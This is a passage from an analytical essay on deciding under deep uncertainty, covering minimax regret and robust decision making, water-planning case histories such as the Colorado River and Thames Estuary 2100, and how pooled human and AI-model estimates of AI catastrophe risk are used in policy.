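Doing nothing has the lowest expected loss if w is below about 19%, monitoring if it is between 19% and 47%, and restricting if it is higher. The government only has to decide which of these ranges contains its confidence that the concerned camp is right, rather than estimate the probability of catastrophe. A minister who puts w at 25% and one who puts it at 40% can both vote for monitoring.

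A minister with equal confidence in the two models should restrict, although restricting is only slightly better than monitoring (7.5 against 7.7). The minister might still prefer monitoring after admitting that the 50% weight is a guess. If the right weight could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, monitoring is at most 0.9 units worse than the best policy, while restricting could be 2.0 units worse. One definition of robustness, used in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses* (Lempert and Collins, 2007), is accepting slightly less than the best performance in return for less sensitivity to assumptions.

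Such thresholds are also a useful check on minimax regret. Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, imagine a robot that falls down some stairs while delivering 1,000 cupcakes. The fall has broken either one cupcake, which the client will tolerate, or ten, which the client won't:

| Action | Payoff if one is broken | Payoff if ten are broken |
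|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10,000 | −10,000 |
| Go back | 0 | 0 |
| Stop and count | 5,001 | −4,999 |

Under minimax regret, the robot should count, because the largest regret from counting is 4,999, against 10,000 for continuing or going back. But counting has the highest expected payoff only if the robot considers the two cases almost exactly equally likely. If it gives either case a 51% probability, it should continue or go back, depending on which case is likelier. Anderson and Zachary construct a case in which no probabilities would justify the minimax regret choice. The case for monitoring in the AI example is stronger, because monitoring is the best policy over a range of 28 percentage points.

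That range depends heavily on the stakes, though. The example assumes that a catastrophe is only 20 times as bad as the restriction. If its harm were 1,000 units instead of 100, monitoring would be best only for weights between about 1.3% and 6.6%, and restricting would be best for anyone who gives A's model more weight than that. Restricting would also be the minimax regret choice. So the example offers little support for monitoring to someone who thinks human extinction is enormously worse than a few lost years of AI progress, unless the late restriction is nearly as effective as the early one.

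### If the warning comes too late

Monitoring works only if the alarm sounds in time and someone acts on it. Suppose the dangerous system has already spread when the alarm sounds, so the restriction removes 30% of the risk instead of 70%. Under A's model, the loss with monitoring is then 1 + 4 + 20 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.3) = 20.2. This is slightly worse than doing nothing, because the tests and the restriction add 5 to the loss and reduce it by only 4.8.

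The choice changes well before that point. With the other numbers unchanged:

| | Minimax regret switches to restricting now if this falls below | Monitoring is no longer best at any weight if this falls below |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the risk that the late restriction removes (70% in the example) | 63% | 50% |
| Chance of an alarm under A's model (80% in the example) | 68% | 45% |

These margins are small. If the alarm sounds 80% of the time but the government acts on only four alarms in five, a late restriction happens 64% of the time under A's model. This is below 68%, so restricting now minimizes the maximum regret.

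Hesitation is a reasonable worry because, as Mengesha and colleagues note, disagreement over where a threshold lies, or whether an AI system has crossed it, can block coordinated action. AI companies publish substantially different thresholds, and outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a system has crossed one. In the pilot, the researchers judged that governments could not use most of the capabilities quickly enough in a crisis unless they had prepared them beforehand. This problem was worst for loss of control and concentration of power, because existing institutions can handle parts of a biological or cyber attack. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities and had no substitute for any of them, so the response would fail if even one were missing.

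An RDM analyst who found these weaknesses would revise the policy, for example by making the alarm more sensitive. Suppose it now sounds 95% of the time under A's model but also 40% of the time under B's, four times as often as before. The expected losses become 12.45 under A and 3.09 under B, and the largest regret falls from 3.8 to 2.97. Accepting many more false alarms is worthwhile here because a missed alarm causes such a large loss if A is right.

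If a late restriction removes only half the risk, monitoring has a regret of 6.25 under A's model even with the sensitive alarm, and restricting now is the minimax-regret choice. The concerned camp might well say that this is the realistic case. The sceptics would probably reply that AI will spread slowly enough to leave time to react. The government would then know which part of the dispute matters for its decision, and could look for evidence on how quickly a restriction would take effect.

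### Choosing the futures

Critics of RDM suspect that it implicitly brings probabilities back in. Suppose analysts run 900 futures that resemble A's model and 100 that resemble B's, and report that restricting is the best policy in 90% of them. That figure isn't strong support for restricting, because it only reflects how many futures of each kind the analysts chose to run.

Mogensen and Thorstad take this objection seriously. To say that a policy does well in "more" futures than another, an analyst needs a way to measure sets of futures, and counting all futures equally works much like giving them equal probabilities. They consider a reply for cases where the analyst instead compares policies over a set of probability distributions. If the evidence doesn't single out one distribution as correct, measuring how many of them favour a policy isn't the same as giving each a probability of being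 correct. They aren't sure how persuasive this reply is, and it doesn't work for futures, since exactly one of those will happen.

The choice of scenarios can distort planning. Of the 15 scenarios in the US Federal Emergency Management Agency's national planning, 12 involved terrorism, and Mengesha and colleagues report that this skewed the resulting list of capabilities. They tried to avoid the problem by classifying AI crises by three yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone intended the harm, and finding a scenario for each of the eight combinations. But when several scenarios fitted a combination, they chose the more severe one, which biases the set towards severe outcomes.

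Minimax regret does not depend on how many futures favor an option, but it is very sensitive to which futures are on the list. Suppose a regulator is setting a single quantity, such as the amount of testing to require, and in each future the results get steadily worse on either side of some best amount. Anderson and Zachary prove that, under conditions like these, just two of the futures determine the answer, even if analysts include hundreds. They warn that the rule often replaces arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

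The best reply is to use the futures to find when a policy fails, rather than to count how often it succeeds. The 19% and 47% thresholds would be the same however many times the analysts ran each model. As another remedy, Anderson and Zachary suggest agreeing on a few core scenarios and treating each extreme variant as less likely than its core. This uses some information about probability, but much less than a full set of probabilities.

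### One extreme model

One extreme opinion can determine the choice under minimax regret, a weakness it shares with the worst-case rule for a range of probabilities. Suppose the government adds a third model, on which the chance of catastrophe without action is 99%, as Yampolskiy estimates, and the alarm is as reliable as under A's model. Under this third model, monitoring would lose 48.6 and restricting 29.8. The largest regret for monitoring rises from 3.8 to 18.8, so the minimax regret choice switches to restricting.

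Mogensen and Thorstad similarly object to rules that judge a policy only by its worst expected result, or by a mixture of its best and worst. They think such rules give too much weight to extreme probabilities, and would prefer to give moderate ones some weight as well.

As a compromise, Halpern and Leung propose giving each probability distribution a weight from 0 to 1, with 1 for the most credible, and multiplying its regrets by that weight before looking for the largest. In the example, if the first two models have a weight of 1 and the 99% model has a weight below about 0.26, monitoring is again the best option. The government only has to judge roughly how credible the extreme model is.

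These weights can also change with evidence, which an unweighted range of probabilities doesn't allow. Each model's weight is multiplied by the probability it gave to what happened, and the weights are then rescaled so that the largest is 1. If A's and B's models both start with a weight of 1 and the alarm sounds, A's weight stays at 1 and B's drops to one-eighth, because A's model gave the alarm a probability of 80% and B's gave it 10%. Halpern and Leung warn that this method is appropriate only if the process producing the evidence is stable, like repeated tosses of the same coin. AI systems change quickly, so a model that predicted the last generation well might deserve less weight than this formula gives it.

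### Options that nobody chooses

Minimax regret has a stranger flaw, which is that its choice can change when an option it had already rejected is removed. In the invented example, suppose the government rules out doing nothing, the policy with the largest regret of the three. Under B's model the best remaining policy is now monitoring, so the regret for restricting falls from 4.91 to 3.42. Monitoring still has a regret of 3.8 under A's model, so the rule switches from monitoring to restricting.

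Adding an option can do the same. Suppose someone proposes a total ban that costs 8 and removes all the risk. The ban would be the best policy under A's model, so monitoring's largest regret rises to 5.8. Under B's model, the ban has a regret of 7.88. Restricting now has the smallest largest regret, at 4.91, so the rule switches from monitoring to restricting. A campaigner who wanted restrictions could therefore get them by proposing a ban that the rule would reject.

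Minimax regret violates a principle that economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) describes the violation as well known. Anderson and Zachary show that any option that is strictly the cheapest in at least one scenario can become the minimax regret choice if someone adds a suitably designed alternative. They are particularly concerned about public projects, where firms that submit proposals could manipulate the result.

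Defenders can point out that the extra option isn't wholly irrelevant. A new option can change the choice between the existing ones only if it beats all of them in some future, and then it shows that they were further from the best possible outcome than anyone had realised. That helps explain the effect, but I doubt it would satisfy a minister who had just watched the recommendation change. It would be safer to agree on the list of policies before calculating any regrets, and to check the result against the weights. Adding the ban doesn't change how the other three policies compare at any given weight, but the ban becomes the best policy for anyone more than about 60% confident in A's model.

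### Why settle for good enough?

Robust satisficing also needs a defence. It isn't obvious why a government should accept a policy that is merely good enough when it could choose the one that is best in the largest number of futures.

Mogensen and Thorstad answer with an analogy to voting that treats each plausible probability distribution as a voter. Choosing the policy that is best under the most distributions is like an ordinary election, where everyone names one favourite. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a combination of carbon taxes and subsidies to a tax alone. If the ballot lists two versions of the combination and its supporters split evenly, each version gets 30% and the tax wins with 40%. Robust satisficing is more like approval voting, where people vote for every option they find acceptable. Most supporters of one combination would presumably approve of the other too, so the split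 does no harm.

This matters for policy because how many versions of an option get listed is largely arbitrary. A government could list one way of doing nothing and a dozen ways of monitoring AI, and a rule that counted only first places would penalise monitoring for having more variants.

The defence works only if the standard for "good enough" is fixed. RDM analysts usually define it as low regret, but Mogensen and Thorstad reject this because regret depends on which other policies are available. They also argue that regret is the wrong measure for catastrophes. If no policy could prevent a runaway greenhouse effect from making the Earth uninhabitable, every policy would have zero regret, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe.

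A fixed standard may not distinguish between policies. If the government in the example insisted on a chance of catastrophe below 1%, all three policies would meet the standard under B's model and none would under A's. The rule would give no guidance, even though restricting cuts the risk under A's model from 20% to 5%. Mogensen and Thorstad also concede that approval voting may be worse than voting methods that need no standard for what is acceptable, and they regard this as the strongest obstacle to their defence.

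They don't think practical experience can settle the matter yet. RDM is a recent method, and its users apply it to policies whose effects will take decades to appear, so there is little evidence about whether it leads to better long-term results. For now, they think the case for robust satisficing has to rest mainly on intuitions about what makes a choice reasonable.

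## Has robust decision making led to better decisions?

Planners have used robust decision making (RDM) for about two decades, mostly for water management. Most published case histories show only that an agency used the method, and the agency might have chosen the same plan anyway. Some show that RDM influenced a plan. Good evidence that it left people better off is very hard to find, because it requires knowing what would have happened without RDM.

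### One water agency, three methods

The nearest thing to a side-by-side test took place at the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which manages water in a fast-growing part of Southern California. The agency's 25-year plan of 2005 ignored climate change. From 2006, RAND researchers examined the plan using scenario planning, scenarios with probabilities attached, and RDM. Raucher and Raucher (2015), in *Embracing Uncertainty*, a report based on interviews with 13 water agencies, describe the results:

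| Method | What it showed | How decision makers reacted |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario planning | The plan would do well in a wetter climate, but a hotter, drier one would require the agency to meet its recycling goals and use water more efficiently | They found it the easiest to understand |
| Scenarios with probabilities | A 7% chance of a shortage if the agency met its goals | They rejected it early because they didn't believe the probabilities |
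| RDM | The main threats were less rain, a strong effect of climate change on imported water, and less water than expected soaking into the ground | They rated it slightly more useful than the others, but found its charts hard to read |

Raucher and Raucher give a mixed account of whether RDM changed the agency's decision. They write that the agency used the RDM results to expand and speed up its investment in recycled water and groundwater desalination. But they also write that the agency later went back to scenario planning, partly because RDM was harder and more expensive and partly because the extra analysis "did not affect their final decision".

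These statements are hard to reconcile. Perhaps RDM increased support for a policy that the simpler method would also have recommended, since scenario planning had already pointed towards more recycling. Richard Atwater, the agency's general manager at the time, couldn't tell whether support for the plan had grown because of the results or because RAND was a respected facilitator.

RDM also worked less well when the analysts considered more futures. They used it to identify the three threats in the table from the plan's original nine scenarios, but when they used more than 2,000 futures, they couldn't find any small set of threats. A long list was not much use to the agency, which wanted a few warning signs to monitor. A study of AI with dozens of uncertain inputs could easily run into the same problem.

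The rejection of the 7% figure is some evidence for keeping rival models apart, because people won't act on a probability they don't believe. But the rejection doesn't show that the figure was wrong, and nobody checked it against later shortages.

### The Colorado River

The largest application of robust decision making concerns the Colorado River, which supplies about 40 million people. In 2012 the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the river's main dams, completed a study with the seven states that share the water. The analysts combined 1,959 possible sequences of river flow, six projections of demand and two sets of reservoir rules into 23,508 futures. They tested existing management in all of them, along with four portfolios of measures to save water or find more of it. In the simulations, a measure began only when a signpost, such as a reservoir's falling water level,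 crossed a set threshold.

According to Raucher and Raucher, the study found that Lake Mead, one of the river's two main reservoirs, was vulnerable if the river's flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year over the long term and less than 13 million over its driest eight years (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres). Both conditions held in 86% of the futures in which the lake fell too low.

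The decade that began in the year of the study was drier than the eight-year drought the study had warned about. The Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) gives the worst ten-year drought on record as 2012 to 2021, when the flow averaged 11.8 million acre-feet. (DMDU stands for decision making under deep uncertainty, the family of methods that includes RDM.)

Lake Mead and Lake Powell kept falling anyway. In August 2026, the U.S. Department of the Interior reported record lows at both lakes in *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations*. Together they held less water than at any time since Lake Powell began filling in 1963. *Shrinking Lake Powell and Lake Mead Water Levels Spark New Record* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that by the end of September, Lake Powell was only 28 feet above the level at which its dam can no longer generate electricity.

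It would be unfair to count this as a failure of RDM, because the 2012 study compared portfolios without telling the states which to adopt, and the main operating rules dated from 2007. The Bureau considered the study a success because the seven states accepted the framework, but thought RDM would need more outreach before it could become the main basis for such political decisions. People used the method and liked it, but it would be hard to name a cut in water use that happened because of it.

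Analysts could run a stronger test by putting the river's actual flows since 2012 through the simulation with each portfolio and estimating how much water the reservoirs would have kept. The estimate would depend on the simulation, but it would be better evidence about outcomes than a survey showing that participants were satisfied.

The Bureau used these methods again to develop replacements for the 2007 rules, which expire in 2026. This was the first time the methods had informed an actual decision in the basin about many resources at once, from water deliveries to fish. For each proposed set of rules, the analysts combined 400 sequences of river flow with three starting reservoir levels, giving 1,200 futures. Callihan (2026) confirms in *Using RiverWare and Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty Analyses* that the final version of the study also used 400 flow sequences.

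The analysts found that a proposal called "Supply Driven" would probably let Lake Powell fall below 3,500 feet in any ten-year drought that averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year. The worst drought on record averaged 11.8 million. This result shows the method at its best, because people who disagree about the probability of another drought can still see that the proposal needs a future wetter than the recent past to keep the lake above that level.

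The Bureau also ranked the proposals by the share of futures in which each met a target. These rankings are less reliable because they depend on how many wet and dry futures the analysts included.

It is harder to tell how much the analysis influenced the final decision. The Bureau built an online tool that let anyone design and test a strategy, and by November 2025 its 791 registered users had created 356 strategies. The tool helped shape two of the proposals, but the government chose neither as it stood. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) instead proposed a ten-year framework, with new operating rules about every two years. RDM analysts often recommend adaptive policies like this, but the Bureau said it proposed this one because the states had failed to agree on anything longer after four years of talks.

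A shared analysis also did not settle who should give up water. The framework that the government adopted in August 2026 put the immediate burden on the river's Lower Basin, and *Feds impose Colorado River cuts as reservoirs hit record lows* (von Kaenel, 2026) described a potential legal fight between the states. By December, Nevada was suing the federal government (Kosnoff, 2026, *Nevada Sues Feds as Lake Mead Hits Historic Lows*).

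A robust policy may also not exist. The Bureau warns that in critically dry futures even unprecedented cuts may not stabilise the reservoirs. Stress tests are still useful in that case, because planners can learn from them that they need to look for new options, but the tests can't make the existing options good enough.

### Plans that change

In Louisiana, where the coast is rapidly losing land to the sea, RAND's work had a more direct effect on policy. The state's 2012 coastal master plan called for spending $50 billion over 50 years. RAND built a planning tool that helped officials choose 109 projects from nearly 400 by comparing how much land each would build or save and how much flood damage it would prevent. The comparison covered only three environmental scenarios, far fewer futures than in the Colorado study. The legislature approved the plan, and the state began building.

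In July 2025 the state cancelled the plan's best-known project, the Mid-Barataria Sediment Diversion, which would have let the Mississippi carry mud into a sinking basin and rebuild marshland there. Construction had begun in 2023, and the state had spent more than $500 million. Officials cited the cost, which had risen to about $3 billion, and the likely harm to fisheries. In October 2025 the state also cancelled a second large diversion, Mid-Breton.

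The 2012 scenarios varied physical conditions such as sea-level rise and sinking land, but didn't include a future in which a new governor opposed the project. A plan that did well across those scenarios might still not survive an election. Opponents of the diversion could reasonably say that an adaptive plan ought to drop a project once its costs become clear, while supporters could say that the state abandoned its best chance of rebuilding land.

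The Environment Agency's Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which protects London from tidal flooding, is a better example of adaptive planning in practice. The government approved it in 2012. Its approach is closely related to RDM, though it isn't an RDM study. The planners worked out sequences of measures that could cope with a sea-level rise of up to 2.7 metres by 2100, instead of choosing one forecast. They also estimated how long each measure would take to build, so they would know when to decide on it. The agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level, and brings decisions forward if conditions change faster than expected.

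In 2023, after a ten-year review, the Environment Agency moved the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier, London's movable flood gates, from 2065 to 2050. It also moved the decision on what should eventually replace or upgrade the barrier from 2050 to 2040. So monitoring led to a change of plan, with decades left to carry it out. It is too early to say whether London will be safer as a result. The city has avoided serious tidal flooding since 2012, but the barrier was already there and would have protected it under a conventional plan too.

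### Do scenarios change what people choose?

Experiments, unlike case histories, can isolate the effect of a decision tool. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery under great uncertainty. Some used a computer tool that presented scenarios of the future, and others used one that presented forecasts. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group was significantly more likely to choose strategies that did well across the whole range of futures. This seems to be mainly because they paid more attention to the worst cases.

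This shows that the way analysts present uncertainty can change a decision, but whether the change is an improvement depends on how likely the worst cases are. Suppose a large catch earns 100 if the fish stock stays healthy and nothing if it collapses, while a small catch earns 60 either way. If the chance of collapse is 10%, the large catch earns 90 on average, so someone who chooses the small one gives up an average of 30 for safety. If the chance is 50%, the large catch earns only 50 on average, and the small catch is better. In the experiment, scenarios made people more likely to choose the small catch, which is an improvement only if they would otherwise have given too little weight to the risk of collapse.

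Other experiments are scarce. Phadnis and colleagues (2017) found only three earlier ones on whether scenario planning affects managers' judgement, all with students. Scenarios made people more confident in one and less confident in another. In the third, they reduced framing bias (the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently). The students in that experiment also thought they had made better decisions, which is weak evidence that they had. Phadnis and colleagues ran their own experiments with people who worked in the relevant field. Using several scenarios made these participants favour more flexible investments.

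*Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) used behavioural experiments and interviews to evaluate scenario discovery, the step in RDM that finds the conditions under which a policy fails. Robert Lempert, who helped develop RDM, co-wrote both this study and the fishery experiment. His involvement doesn't make the results wrong, but independent teams should repeat the experiments before anyone relies heavily on the results.

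### Seventeen models of one epidemic

Epidemiologists have tried something closer to what a planner would want from the AI camps. Katriona Shea and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to use several disease models together. Each team first models the same policies alone, so that no team copies another. The teams then discuss their results to clear up differences in how they understood the task, while keeping real scientific disagreements, and run their models again.

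Shea and colleagues (2023) tested this process early in the COVID-19 pandemic, using seventeen models to assess ways of reopening workplaces in a mid-sized US county. The models gave very different numbers of infections but ranked the policies in nearly the same order. In the combined results, up to half the population could be infected if workplaces reopened fully, and keeping them restricted cut the median number of infections by 82%. Li and colleagues (2017) had earlier compared 37 Ebola models. Those models' forecasts of cases also differed widely, but most ranked reducing transmission at funerals and in the community as the two best options.

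This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that AI experts can agree on policies without agreeing on probabilities. However, the agreement in the county study was about health. The researchers found a strong trade-off between preventing infections and keeping workplaces open, and found no intermediate policy that did well on both. Officials still had to decide how many prevented infections would justify an extra month of closure, and that decision depends on the size of the numbers.

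The same thing happens in the invented AI example from the previous section. The chance of catastrophe that remains under each policy is:

| Policy | Camp A's model | Camp B's model |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict now | 5% | 0.03% |
| Monitor and be ready | 8.8% | 0.11% |
| Do nothing | 20% | 0.12% |

The two models rank the policies in the same order on safety alone. But once the costs are included, restricting is best under A's model and worst under B's. A panel of AI experts might therefore agree closely about which policies reduce risk but still disagree about which policy is best overall.

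The disease models also had more in common than the AI camps do. Each was built on the assumption that infections spread through contact between people, so all of them were likely to predict that fewer contacts would mean fewer infections. AI experts might disagree even on whether some measures, such as merging AI companies into one national project, would raise or lower the risk.

The county study also supports pooling. The seventeen models' combined projections for the next six months were close to what happened in real counties of that size. The rankings are harder to check, because a county that reopened fully can't show what would have happened if it had stayed closed.

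### Is the evidence for pooling better?

Researchers have scored pooled forecasts against thousands of outcomes in tournaments, prediction markets and epidemic ensembles, mostly on short-range questions. RDM has no comparable evidence. But the scores support only the narrower claim that pooling makes forecasts more accurate, not that it leads to better decisions. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission averaged its experts' estimates for years, but that doesn't show whether the averages made reactors safer.

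RDM would be difficult to score even if researchers tried, because a robust policy is partly a form of insurance. Suppose a policy costs 1 unit more than the alternative every decade and saves 20 units in a bad decade, and one decade in ten is bad. On average it gains 1 unit per decade, but nine times out of ten, someone who looks back on a single decade will see only the cost. Even with ten independent cases, each covering one decade, there is a 35% chance that none includes a bad decade. A handful of case histories, even careful ones, therefore couldn't show whether the policy was worthwhile.

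Researchers have made little effort to find out whether robust decision making leads to better decisions. A review by the European Environment Agency, *Looking back on looking forward*, found a shortage of research on scenario planning in environmental policy. It also found that even well-made scenarios can fail to influence policy if they contain irrelevant information, lack support from key people or don't fit the organisation meant to use them.

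The people who report on an RDM study also tend to be those who developed or paid for it. RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study* describes a stress test of the district's 2015 water plan. The district paid for the test, RAND carried it out, and the full study remains unpublished. The district has used such methods since its 2010 plan, which suggests that it finds them valuable but doesn't show whether the water supply became more reliable.

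The resources RDM requires also limit its use. The managers at the Inland Empire agency needed a consultant to run the analysis and explain the charts, and most water utilities don't have enough computing power to do it themselves. Workman, Darch and colleagues (2021) want governments to use RDM for climate policy, but in *Climate policy decision making in contexts of deep uncertainty* they accept that it may take more resources than developing new scenarios with existing models. RDM also needs a model that runs quickly and adapts easily, because analysts have to run the model many times.

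Workman and colleagues think the expense would be justified. Climate models that search for the cheapest path to a temperature target tend to rely on removing huge amounts of carbon dioxide from the air later in the century, with technologies unproven at that scale. An RDM study would test which climate plans still work if carbon removal fails. That is worth knowing, and a single best forecast can easily obscure it. But their paper only proposes such a study, so it makes a case for RDM without showing that it works.

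Raucher and Raucher conclude that utilities can follow RDM's basic principles without extensive modelling, so they may get some of the benefit with less work. Denver's water utility, using ordinary scenario planning, recognised that it could preserve options instead of investing fully at once, for example by buying land for a reservoir that it may never need to build. At the Inland Empire agency, the most useful part of the process was meeting regularly with people with a stake in the plan. If most of the value comes from such meetings, simulating 20,000 futures may add little.

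### Why AI is harder than water

The Colorado River states disagree bitterly about who should use less water, but they can all work with the same simulation of the river. No such model exists for AI. No accepted equation links how a company trains a system to the goals the system ends up with, or a laboratory's safety budget to the chance of catastrophe. Analysts would have to invent these relationships, and their conclusions could reflect those assumptions more than reality.

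A defender of RDM would reply that the model only has to show what follows from each camp's assumptions, not predict anything. Workman and colleagues cite advice to treat deeply uncertain problems superficially before building a formal model. The reply is fair for simple findings, such as that a plan to restrict AI after an alarm is useless if the restriction comes too late. It is weaker for a claim that one policy succeeds in more futures than another, because that claim depends on every invented relationship in the model.

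Adaptive plans also depend on reliable measurements. Engineers can measure the level of Lake Powell to the nearest foot, and no state can plausibly deny that it is falling. The results of tests for dangerous AI abilities are much easier to dispute. A trigger that both camps accept in advance would help, but it would be harder to define than a lake level of 3,500 feet.

Governments also have less time to act on AI. London's planners found in 2023 that they had to raise some defences sooner than expected, but they still had 27 years to do it. The Colorado states spent four years failing to agree on new rules while the reservoirs fell. AI companies might release many generations of systems in four years, so a government that waits for a warning before it starts negotiating could easily be too late.

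The worst outcomes also differ in whether people could recover from them. An empty reservoir would do enormous damage, but it could refill after several wet years, and the states could learn from their mistakes. After human extinction, nobody would be left to revise the plan. Adaptive planning can still help with AI if smaller failures come first and people respond to them, but the camps disagree, among other things, about whether that will happen.

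## How are divided estimates used in AI policy today?

Most pooled figures quoted in AI policy debates are survey medians. In the early 2020s, Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records, instead dropped its members' highest and lowest forecasts and published the geometric mean of the remaining odds. Since September 2026 there has also been a pooled estimate entirely from AI models.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard that launched with four of the most capable language models. AIRO collects each model's probability that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity, and reports the unweighted median. On 10 September the median was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. LEAP, the institute's panel of human experts, had given 2% by 2050 and 5% by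 2100.

The choice of average makes little difference here. For 2050, the four models' forecasts ran from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%, so the other two forecasts, from Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.5 Pro, must average 6%. The arithmetic mean of all four is about 5.3%, the geometric mean of their odds gives about 4.5%, and Samotsvety's rule would give about 6%.

Even small differences would matter if a law required action above a certain threshold. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) proposes giving forecasting programs read-only access to AI companies' code, training runs and research notes. The programs would estimate the chance of specific disasters over the next one to twelve months, and high enough estimates would trigger regulation. If the threshold were 5%, forecasts like AIRO's for 2050 would trigger regulation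 when pooled by the median or arithmetic mean, but not by the geometric mean. Such a law would have to specify the pooling rule as well as the threshold, and companies would have good reason to lobby over both.

### What agreement among AI models can show

Three of AIRO's four models put the risk by 2050 between 4.5% and 7.5%. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three people working separately, because language models are trained on much the same text, which presumably includes the published arguments and estimates of both human camps. Two of the four models come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. If four forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging their forecasts reduces the error variance by only 7.5%.

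Models from different companies can make the same mistake. N8 Programs (2026), in *Modern LLMs Don’t Know What Yudkowsky and Soares Think of Them*, asked several models whether the AI safety writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that the welfare of current AI systems matters for its own sake. Google's and OpenAI's models gave similar dismissive answers, and only Anthropic's Fable 5.2 replied that both writers take the question seriously. Readers can check these answers against the writers' published work, but they can't yet check a forecast for 2050.

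Still, the agreement makes it less likely that the 6% is a quirk of one model, and it is some evidence of what a capable reader would conclude from the published arguments. The models also don't simply repeat a common source, since Opus 5's forecast was at most a third of Fable 5.1's even though Anthropic made both.

More worryingly, AI and human forecasters may share an error. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters of both kinds gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and AI solved one in September. If AIRO's models underestimate AI progress, their risk estimates may be too low. When each model assumed faster progress over the next six months (the 75th percentile of its own forecast), its estimated chance of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4.

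The most useful forecasts for policy would be estimates of how much a given measure would change the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute has published preliminary AIRO forecasts for different policy scenarios. But according to Alexander, AI forecasters did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier.

Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead people about cause and effect. Suppose catastrophe is more likely in futures where governments impose emergency restrictions on AI. The restrictions might be raising the risk, or governments might be imposing them only after alarming accidents. To test how well AI forecasters can distinguish causation from correlation, the institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can replay a saved position with exactly one change.

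Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, likes that AIRO also covers smaller disasters, which people can observe and learn from. But Harford questions whether exchanging probabilities of doom is a good way to start a serious conversation. He recalls the planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Their forecast might have been exactly right, but they hadn't asked whether that power would come from mainframes or laptops. AIRO's 6% likewise doesn't show which kind of catastrophe to prepare for.

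### Should governments use these probabilities at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on any of these figures. They don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic activity, but they say officials who restrict people's freedom must justify the restriction to those people, and can't do so with a probability that the forecaster can't explain.

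Forecasters can defend a probability by pointing to past cases, a reliable theory or their own record. They have both cases and theory for asteroid strikes, since astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor think that extinction from AI has no comparable cases or theory, so forecasters can point only to their own record.

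One thought experiment shows how little a forecaster's track record can prove about tiny risks. The first forecaster always knows an event's true probability. The second gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%, and so overestimates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each would have to make around 100 million forecasts for us to be 95% sure that the first gets the better logarithmic score, or around a trillion with the Brier score.

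Those numbers are so large because Narayanan and Kapoor give the two forecasters different questions, and chance differences between the two sets outweigh the difference in skill. If both forecasters answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under either score, and about a thousand would be enough if every event had a true probability below 1%. An AI forecaster could easily answer a thousand such questions, so researchers could in principle test whether it exaggerates small risks. But a good result on rare storms and bankruptcies would be only weak evidence of its accuracy on extinction, so Narayanan and Kapoor's broader doubt still applies.

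They also doubt that pooling makes these forecasts more accurate, since the forecasters may share a bias. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and the forecasting community overlaps heavily with effective altruism. The essay leaves out reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, on the grounds that those who call for restrictions carry the burden of proof.

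Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. One reader replied that the policies should also do more good than harm if the risk is high. The reply is a good one, because under Narayanan and Kapoor's requirement a policy can be rejected on the sceptics' model alone. In the invented example with three policies, only doing nothing would meet the requirement, although it had the largest regret of the three.

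Another reader pointed out that a stated probability is often unclear about whether it already allows for efforts to prevent the catastrophe. An expert might say 1% because they expect governments to act. If a government then decided not to act because the estimate was only 1%, it would undermine the assumption behind that estimate.

In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) is very worried about extinction from AI but has more sympathy for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument than most people who share that worry do. Courts exclude rumours, even though rumours can carry information, and Cotra thinks science needs similarly conservative rules about what counts as evidence. If governments relaxed those rules, Cotra would expect vaccine bans sooner than careful AI regulation.

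Cotra objects that science may be too slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, about eighty years before anything like a scientific consensus. AI changes much faster than the climate does. In 2025 the evaluator METR reported a randomised trial in which AI tools from early that year seemed to make programmers slightly slower. When METR tried to study newer tools, programmers dropped out or changed their tasks because they didn't want to risk working without AI. Cotra thinks conservative norms have a serious chance of "getting us killed", but still sees some hope that a consensus could form in time to support serious technical standards.

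### Setting the models side by side

Until there is a consensus, governments can compare the rival models directly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a report for policymakers, describes three views of AI's trajectory and discusses why the camps disagree.

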